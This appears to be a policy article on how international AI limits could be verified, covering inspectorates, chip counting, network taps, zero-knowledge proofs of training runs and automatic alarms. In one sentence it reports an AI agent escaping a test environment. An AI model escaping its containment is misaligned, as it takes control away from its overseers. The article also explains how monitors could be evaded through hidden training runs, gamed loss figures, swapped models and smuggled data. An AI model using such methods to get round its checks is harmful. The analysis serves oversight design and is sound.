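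China's suspicion is easier to understand given that American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UN camera equipment in Iraq. But the dispute over location checks is an imperfect guide to a treaty, because the checks would have enforced American export controls, China had not agreed to them, and it would have received no comparable information about American data centres. The X-ray scanner at the Soviet missile factory is a better precedent for supporters, since both governments had agreed on what it would measure and the Soviet side could check the images. Consent also matters to chip buyers. In December 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it had built software for tracking a chip's location, which customers could choose to install.

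### Rivals would cheat

Trump's version of this objection is that the US would lose ground to China. In a post on 14 September 2026, he alleged a conspiracy against AI and data centres and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Schwartz (2026), in *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*, reports that he dismissed safety concerns as a hoax that would ruin the industry and give China a competitive edge.

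This is a serious argument against rules that bind only American companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, is open to it. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An American department would have no right to inspect a Chinese data centre, so the law could not by itself reassure anyone about China. (Some critics have a different complaint. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists.)

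The argument is weaker against a limit that both countries accept and verify, because it then depends on whether China could cheat without being caught in time. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Amodei proposed systems that would let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

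The Soviet biological programme is the obvious example for the objection that rivals would cheat on AI limits, since the Soviet Union built a secret weapons industry after promising to have none. Supporters of limits can fairly reply that the treaty had no inspectors, so the case is a better argument for verification than against limits. Syria is harder for them to explain, because it hid much of its chemical programme for over a decade from inspectors who had a right to go anywhere.

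Speed makes the problem worse for AI. The IAEA needed less than a year to show that North Korea's plutonium declaration was false, which was quick by nuclear standards, but a developer could finish an illegal training run and copy the result in that time. To use invented figures, if inspectors had a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret run, they would detect a four-month run before it ended about 59 per cent of the time, and a two-month run 36 per cent of the time. Daley argues that if a system detects a run only after someone has copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants monitoring during training and consequences agreed in advance.

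Supporters' best answer is that an agreement does not have to last forever or catch every violation. Wasil thinks an agreement should aim to gain time, perhaps ten years or perhaps fifty, for research on controlling advanced AI, and expects compliance to vary over that period. Daley describes a more modest bargain in which each side warns the other about large training runs without promising to stop. A member that cheated would gain less, because honest members could keep developing AI too, but the agreement would also do less to reduce the risk.

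### A yardstick that rivals could share

American developers have started a related argument about what a shared limit should measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of how well its models predict text. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure, and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

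Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improve. Shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a recent example from OpenAI itself. The company said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment. But the proposal did not set a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty for breaking the rules.

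The measure they favour is perplexity. A model that predicts text gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. If it gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *p*<sub>N</sub>, then

perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, the same as a random pick from four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

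Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. He argues that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a second stage of training in which models learn from feedback on their attempts at tasks such as writing code. Loss describes the model before this stage, so two developers could report the same figure even if one then used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning and produced a far more capable model.

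Perplexity can also mislead because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, each encoding it in 400 bits. The first splits the passage into 100 tokens and has a perplexity of 2<sup>4</sup>, or 16. The second splits it into 130 tokens and has a perplexity of about 8.4. The parties could fix this by measuring bits per letter. Choosing the test passage is harder, because a developer who knows it in advance can adjust the model to do badly on it and so appear to be under the limit. If developers keep their own test passages secret, nobody else can repeat the measurement.

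Supporters can point out that North Korea's false figure for plutonium was useful because it gave inspectors a specific claim to test. A declared loss would do the same, since an inspector could check it by running the model. But the IAEA could rely on the fixed rate at which plutonium decays into americium, whereas a developer could change its model before the test. The exchange also took place between two American companies, which face the same courts and hire from the same pool of researchers. American and Chinese developers would have fewer such ties to rely on if they doubted each other's numbers.

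### The inspector would not be neutral

Washington and Beijing each seem more comfortable with the form of oversight they would influence most. Helberg's partnerships of free-market economies leave little room for China. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes national and international standards and argues that the United States should lead. China prefers the UN, where it has a Security Council veto and support from many developing countries. Trump's word "globalist" expresses a wider distrust of any body that might tell Americans what to do, and a more carefully chosen inspectorate might not overcome it.

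The objection that inspectors might spy rests mainly on the UN's experience in Iraq. Some UN inspectors there did spy, and many were on loan from their own governments. The UN tried to fix this weakness by employing the next inspectorate's staff itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention also partly addresses the problem by barring citizens of the accusing and accused states from joining a challenge inspection. For AI, this rule would exclude the Americans and Chinese who know most about advanced models, so the inspectorate would need to find enough experts elsewhere.

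A neutral inspectorate might also be powerless. Like the IAEA and the OPCW, it would probably depend on the Security Council for heavy penalties, which the United States and China can each veto. A great power can also leave an agreement, as the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt the value of a favourable report that Washington could ignore.

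Supporters of AI limits might do better to stop seeking neutral inspectors. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear plants, and neither has to believe the other's inspectors are impartial. American and Chinese inspectors could work the same way, perhaps under the jointly governed technical secretariat that Daley proposes. But Brazil and Argentina started with more trust than the United States and China have now, and a body that both governments control could deadlock. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids deadlock over challenge inspections by letting them go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them.

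### The burden would be unequal

China has complained for years about unequal access to AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to obstruct other countries' development, an obvious reference to American export controls. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Many countries are receptive to the complaint, and in 2024 more than 140 co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN on helping developing countries build their AI abilities.

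Some people who favour more oversight share this worry. The leaders who asked for verification in September 2026 insisted that it be done "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wants companies to share full records of what their AI agents do, which would make many developers more nervous about exposing their secrets.

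These are mostly complaints about who gets the technology, and only indirectly about who gets inspected. The two issues became connected under the NPT. Brazil refuses the Additional Protocol partly on the grounds that the nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons while demanding ever more inspection of everyone else. South Africa shared that complaint but still concluded a Protocol, and its president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the call for AI verification, so a sense of unfairness does not have to lead to refusal.

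An AI agreement could also spread the burden of inspection differently from the NPT. If inspections applied only to the largest training runs, most of the sites would be in the United States and China, and most developing countries would have nothing to inspect. Under equal rules, the United States might well receive the most inspections. If it had twelve sites above the threshold and China had three (both numbers are invented), American companies would host four times as many inspections as Chinese companies, and the US government could be the one to object that the burden is unequal.

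That gives supporters a good answer to developing countries but not to the American government. President Johnson faced a milder version of the problem in 1967 because he could offer American civil nuclear plants for inspection and exclude military ones. With AI, the same data centre may serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day, which would make it much harder to decide which sites to exclude.

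The answer to developing countries' objections could also stop being true if members lowered the compute limit to keep up with better training methods. Smaller data centres in Kenya or South Africa might then come under inspection before those countries had models to match the leaders'. Negotiators could reduce this risk by promising access to AI in return, as NPT members promised help with peaceful nuclear energy. Brazil's experience suggests setting dates for such promises, since the nuclear-weapon states agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but accepted no deadline for completing it.

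## Could AI limits be checked with less intrusion?

A government that would not open a data centre to foreign inspectors might still let them check one fact about it, such as whether anyone there had trained a model above a compute limit. It is hard to let them check this without also revealing the training method or an intelligence agency's work on nearby servers. Engineers and policy researchers have proposed several ways to do this, though most are still designs.

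In 2024, Wasil and colleagues made an early list of ten ways to check AI limits. Five, such as satellite images and customs data, need no access to the suspected country. Three send inspectors to data centres, chip factories or developers' offices. The last two rely on chips that report their location or use. Inspectors in a data centre can count the chips, but they probably can't find out about training runs unless the chips have kept logs. Much of the later research is about producing such logs without revealing the training method.

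Harack and colleagues published a much longer assessment in July 2025. They made four pessimistic assumptions: algorithms would improve rapidly, training would be spread across small data centres, armed forces and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work too. They concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and with serious effort could probably verify rules for data centres within a few years. They expected detailed rules for AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices to remain very hard to check. They also concluded that research and policy changes made now could make later agreements cheaper and safer to verify.

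The assumptions cover political as well as technical difficulties, but the hopeful findings still depend on governments wanting verification. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that AI computing will stay largely unverifiable without political will.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, electricity readings and customs data | In use for other purposes | Reveal little about what the computers are doing |
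| Visits with managed access | Long practice at nuclear sites, none under an AI treaty | Inspectors remember what they see |
| Sealed processing on existing chips | On sale | Resistance to attack by a state |
| Private tests on private data | Demonstrated between organisations on good terms | No site that rival states both trust |
| AI auditor that answers only true-or-false questions | Prototype | Repeated questions can draw out secrets |
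| Taps that fingerprint a data centre's traffic | Detailed design | Undeclared sites |
| Mathematical proof of how a training run went | Design, with a first version perhaps three years away | Newer kinds of model |
| New monitoring features inside chips | Research | Years to design, make and install |
| Data centre that rivals run jointly | Idea | Location, security and control |

### Watching power and counting chips

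Outside monitoring needs nobody's consent, but a dishonest operator can defeat much of it. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the power draw of the A100, an older Nvidia chip. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of arithmetic. The figure fell to about 6 per cent under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier re-run the declared work.

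Counting chips is more promising because few factories can make the most advanced ones. Suppose inspectors count 100,000 advanced chips leaving the only such factory in Norland, the invented country. Norland's declared data centres hold 90,000, and records of exports and scrapping account for another 7,000. The missing 3,000 are a clue that there may be an undeclared site, and inspectors could not have found that clue by visiting only the declared ones. Inspectors could count the chips at the factory gate, as they did with missiles at the Soviet factory, without seeing how Norland makes them. The count would miss smuggled chips and any that the factory made before inspections began.

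Krawec compared 24 IAEA verification tools with what AI would need, and rated voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible, less so than a database of public information but more so than compulsory hardware inventories. The easiest tools are therefore those that require the least from a state with something to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only whether methods of tracking and controlling chips are technically feasible, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Norland's objections would probably fall into one of those three categories.

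### Records that hide the method

Several designs from 2026 rely on a digital fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can practically reconstruct the file from its fingerprint. Norland can therefore hand over the fingerprint today to commit itself to the file's contents without revealing them.

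*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies this to everything that enters or leaves a data centre, building on the network taps proposed by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. In Norland it would work roughly like this:

1. Taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world fingerprint the traffic. Inspectors receive only the fingerprints.
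2. Norland stores the original data.
3. Inspectors later pick some fingerprints at random.
4. Norland sends the matching originals to a secure facility, where computers compare them with the fingerprints and repeat the declared work.
5. Inspectors learn whether the results agree.

Norland would worry that the taps were secretly sending more than fingerprints. The design therefore splits the light in the optical fibre, so that Norland gets a copy of everything the inspectors receive. Neither side has to trust a chip the other has made, which would avoid the problem Nvidia had over the H20, when it could not easily prove that its chip had no backdoor.

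Random checks can catch fairly small lies. If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 0.96

If only one record in 10,000 is false, the same number of checks has a 27 per cent chance.

The checks also require a computer to give exactly the same answer when it repeats the same work. AI chips often seem not to, because tiny rounding differences build up. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker who knows the right details of the setup can reproduce a trained model's answers to questions down to the last bit, so a cheat cannot blame a mismatch on rounding.

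The taps do not directly stop secret work inside the data centre, but they make it hard to get the results out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that measures how much of the outgoing traffic the declared work can explain. If a site sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day and declared work explains all but 0.1 per cent, one gigabyte a day could still carry hidden data. A model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 810 gigabytes, so smuggling it out at that rate would take more than two years, but a ten-page summary of a secret experiment could leave within seconds.

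A more ambitious proposal uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang would have a developer publish fingerprints of its data, starting model and design before training. During the run, the developer would also fingerprint intermediate results, while taps recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor could then pick any step and require the developer to prove that the step followed the declared plan. The auditor could confirm that the run had stayed below a compute limit without seeing the model's design.

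Earlier researchers estimated that such proofs would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their approach would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, mostly to make the results repeatable. They expect a usable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which would mean mid-2029. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Leading developers increasingly rely on the last two, so the first version might not work on the models that governments worry about most.

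Building new monitoring features into the chips would take even longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate six to ten years, while Harack and colleagues think equipment outside the chip might need only several months of focused work. Some chip-based proposals would also let rivals block training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews schemes in which a large training run starts only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. A government that won't show a rival its training logs is unlikely to accept such a scheme.

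### Testing on neutral ground

Inspectors checking a limit on what models can do would have to test the models. The developer would want to keep the model secret, and the inspectors would want to keep their tests secret so that nobody could train the model to pass them. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. Each side would bring its secrets in encrypted form, both would review the testing software, and only the results would leave.

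Some of the technology for less intrusive checks already works. Some leading AI chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. It also points out that software can discard whatever it doesn't need for the task, while a human inspector can't promise to forget. But the three organisations were on good terms, whereas rival states might use their intelligence services to try to break into each other's machines.

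*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a prototype for answering questions that are hard to reduce to a calculation, such as whether software does what its owner says. An AI auditor inside a sealed part of a computer reads the private material and answers the inspectors' true-or-false questions. In one version, the owner must trust an outside AI company with some of the data, which would suit a business better than a defence ministry.

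Even true-or-false answers can reveal a lot if inspectors may ask as many questions as they like. An inspector who wanted to know how many chips a site had could ask whether the number was above 500,000, then above 250,000 or 750,000, and so on. Twenty such questions would identify the exact number among a million possibilities. The parties would therefore have to agree on which questions inspectors could ask and how often, as well as on the machine that answers them.

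A test also covers only the copy of the model that the developer brings. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not confirm that a provider was serving the model it had tested. Inspectors could use the taps to check this by re-running random samples of a data centre's traffic with the tested model. If the answers differed, they would know that the developer had swapped the model.

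None of this equipment can measure how dangerous a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that states might ideally approve each model on the basis of a safety case, an argument that the model is safe enough. It uses training compute as a stand-in because AI safety is still poorly understood. Two rivals could see the same test results in private at a neutral laboratory and still disagree by a factor of 20 about the risk.

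### Why inspectors would still visit

Fingerprinting the traffic is pointless if a data centre has a cable that inspectors don't know about. The design assumes that someone monitors the building to make sure all traffic passes through the taps, so inspectors would still be needed on site. They would trace cables, check seals and count machines, but would have no reason to read training logs. Under managed access, as at nuclear sites, the host could cover screens and labels while they worked.

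Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, so that later inspections expose less. This would cost little for data centres not yet built. They also suggest research on data centres in shipping containers, which armed forces could move to secret locations after inspection. Iran refuses to let inspectors see its uranium because it fears that a site will become a target once inspectors know where it is. Movable data centres might ease that fear, but undeclared ones would be harder to find.

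To check compliance with rules about research methods, inspectors would have to talk to people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes interviews with researchers, citing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors interview staff at a site. In an interview, a nervous engineer can give away secrets that a fingerprint would not reveal. Harack and colleagues think states could set up personnel-based checks fairly quickly but should not rely on them alone.

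### Who inspects under existing treaties?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for precedents in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties dating from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from an international body carry out 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in multilateral treaties but only 4.9 per cent in bilateral ones. In the rest, the parties inspect each other. The researchers see this as a strong precedent for giving a multilateral AI treaty its own inspectorate. They argue that many countries could not easily coordinate hundreds of mutual inspections, and that a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

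The percentages are based on small numbers. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database but counts 31 treaties. It reports that the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms. The other 38 mechanisms are multilateral, so 47.4 per cent is 18 of them, and a single treaty with several mechanisms could account for many of those 18. Even in multilateral treaties, the parties inspect each other slightly more often than an institution does. If the agreement that matters most is between the United States and China, the bilateral figure is the better guide, and it points to mutual inspection.

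Chennery and colleagues find that institutions handle nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms, but only 21 per cent of all mechanisms. This shows that negotiators usually wanted an institution to step in when one state accuses another. It does not show that the arrangement works, because the database records what treaties provide for, including rights that nobody has used.

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 treaties from 0 to 100 on how intensively they verify compliance, giving extra weight to the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections happen automatically. START I (59), New START (57) and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (54) scored highest, and all three were agreements between Washington and Moscow. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. Multilateral treaties had weaker verification even when the weapons were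 equally dangerous. *Who watches the watchers* similarly found that treaties with more members provided for more consultation but gave inspectors weaker powers. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose, and strong verification did not protect every agreement. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal, which scored 49.

### An alarm instead of an accuser

No state has used its right to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that AI inspections should not depend on one government being willing to accuse another. They propose a global network to monitor electricity grids, chip exports, patterns of cloud computing and data that operators volunteer. An unusual pattern of compute use would automatically trigger an inspection.

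One argument is that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. This may partly explain why states were reluctant to request one in Syria, but they also feared exposing their sources, finding nothing and inviting retaliation. An automatic alarm would ease all three fears, because no government would have to reveal its intelligence or take the blame for an empty search. However, the protector could still block penalties if inspectors found something.

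Someone would have to decide how unusual a pattern must be to trigger an alarm, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave this for later work. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network checks 200 data centres every week, or 10,400 checks a year, and that one site a year breaks the rules. A sensitive alarm might catch the violator 80 per cent of the time but go off in 1 per cent of checks where nothing is wrong, while a stricter alarm might catch the violator half the time and go off in 0.1 per cent of those checks.

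| | Sensitive alarm | Strict alarm |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | About 104 | About 10 |
| Chance of catching the violator | 80% | 50% |
| Share of inspections that find a violation | Less than 1% | About 5% |

A seismologist or a statistician could improve such figures, but could not say whether a better chance of catching one guilty site is worth 94 extra visits to innocent ones. That is a political choice, like the choice between three and seven inspections in 1963. If the treaty fixed the threshold, members would have to agree to every change, while AI training methods might change within months. If the inspectorate set it, each government would want to know who worked there. Publishing the threshold would let a cheat work out how much it could get away with, but keeping it secret would leave hosts unable to check that inspectors had applied it fairly. The inspectorate could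 perhaps hand over a cryptographic fingerprint of the threshold in advance and reveal the number after a year.

False alarms could also destroy the agreement. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that the deal will quickly collapse if inspectors treat every technical fault as a deliberate violation, but that the system will deter less cheating if states can blame their violations on faults. It proposes studying typical false alarms before the system is used, and agreeing on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a clear finding of error or malice. An alarm in Norland might first lead to a written question, then to a re-run of some stored work, and only then to a visit. These steps would spare innocent hosts most visits, though a secret training run might finish before inspectors arrive.

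States that avoid requesting challenge inspections might not welcome inspections triggered automatically. Automatic triggers would help potential accusers, but a government that signs a treaty also has to consider being inspected itself. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accepted challenge inspections that another government would have to request, at some political risk, and no government has requested one. An automatic alarm would certainly go off, most often in the countries with the most data centres. The United States, which passed a law in 1998 letting its president refuse chemical inspections, would probably insist on a similar exception.

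The 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, whose monitoring network Andersson Sundén and colleagues take as a model, gives another reason for doubt. Its negotiators were willing to automate detection but left the decision to inspect to governments. The network's 337 facilities for detecting explosions gather data around the clock, but a suspicious tremor would not trigger an inspection. A member state would have to request one, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve it. The treaty has never come into force, so nobody has tried this procedure.

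The best precedent for inspecting states without accusing them is probably the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Wan and colleagues give it a score of 36, well above most treaties on less dangerous weapons, partly because its inspections are automatic. Each member must accept a quota of flights, so a flight does not imply suspicion. Inspectors checking AI limits could similarly mix visits prompted by an alarm with visits chosen at random, without revealing which were which. But quotas did not stop the largest members from leaving Open Skies, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

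### When better analysis reveals more secrets

All these methods should improve as AI does. In August 2026 Daley argued that this could make agreement harder, because software that is better at finding a prohibited training run is also better at working out secrets from the same data.

Even if each report revealed only that a laboratory was below the limit, a series of them could show how often it runs experiments. Records of when chips are out of service could show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who combined these reports and records with satellite images, electricity use, job advertisements and scientific papers might work out when the next model was due. Such inferences would feed the cycle of withheld data and growing demands that Daley fears. His central claim is that improving one part of the system can make another worse.

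This can undo a working agreement. In the earlier example of two states bargaining over access, halving the harm from exposure allowed them to agree on any level of access from 0.6 to 1. Suppose better AI then makes each unit of access 20 per cent more likely to reveal cheating but two and a half times as revealing of secrets. Inspectors would now need access of only 0.5, but the host would accept no more than 0.4, so the states could no longer agree even though monitoring had improved.

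Whether real analysis would shift the balance this way is unknown. Daley gives no measurements, and with other numbers the same progress would make agreement easier. The argument also applies more strongly to power readings and chip logs, which contain details a future analyst could exploit, than to a fingerprint, which should reveal very little about the original file, however clever the analyst. Daley's warning is therefore a reason to prefer sealed records to raw data, even where raw data would be easier to collect.

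### Filterability and its limits

Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The technology and institutions used for monitoring should separate information about whether a state is complying from everything else. The host should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore irrelevant secrets would not be enough. The idea develops Jane Vaynman's point that a state needs to see that the other side controls the information it collects.

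A technical body would state what each method can reveal and to what kind of adversary. It would test how much information leaks when inspectors repeat a question or combine the answers with other data, and it would limit how long they keep any information. The fibre splitter is a good example of what Daley wants because Norland can see every message that goes to the inspectors, whereas it can't see what an inspector remembers.

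The evidence that this can work is still thin. Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he cautions that it does not show the same could be done for a whole inspection system facing a hostile state. He regards it as conjecture that AI monitoring can be made filterable against such an adversary. The rules would also cover only what inspectors collect. An intelligence service could still combine an official "yes" with its own satellite images and informants' reports, so some information would leak under any treaty.

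Someone also has to check filterability by inspecting the taps, the software and the deletion of old records, and that person will learn something from this monitoring too. Daley accepts this and hopes only to slow the cycle of suspicion.

He also wants to make it harder for opponents to reject an agreement because some cheating might still be possible, as they did over underground cavities in the test-ban talks. Both sides would agree in advance on which threats to test, disclose who paid for the tests and let independent teams repeat them. They would publish the conclusions and the margins of error but not the methods, which could help someone evade the checks. A government determined to reject the treaty could still say that the margins were too wide.

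Joint testing can begin before there is a treaty. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty later used. AI is developing too fast for a process that long, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. American and Chinese engineers might begin with a small cluster of computers that contains no real secrets. One team would try to hide a training run, and the other would try to learn more than the rules allow.
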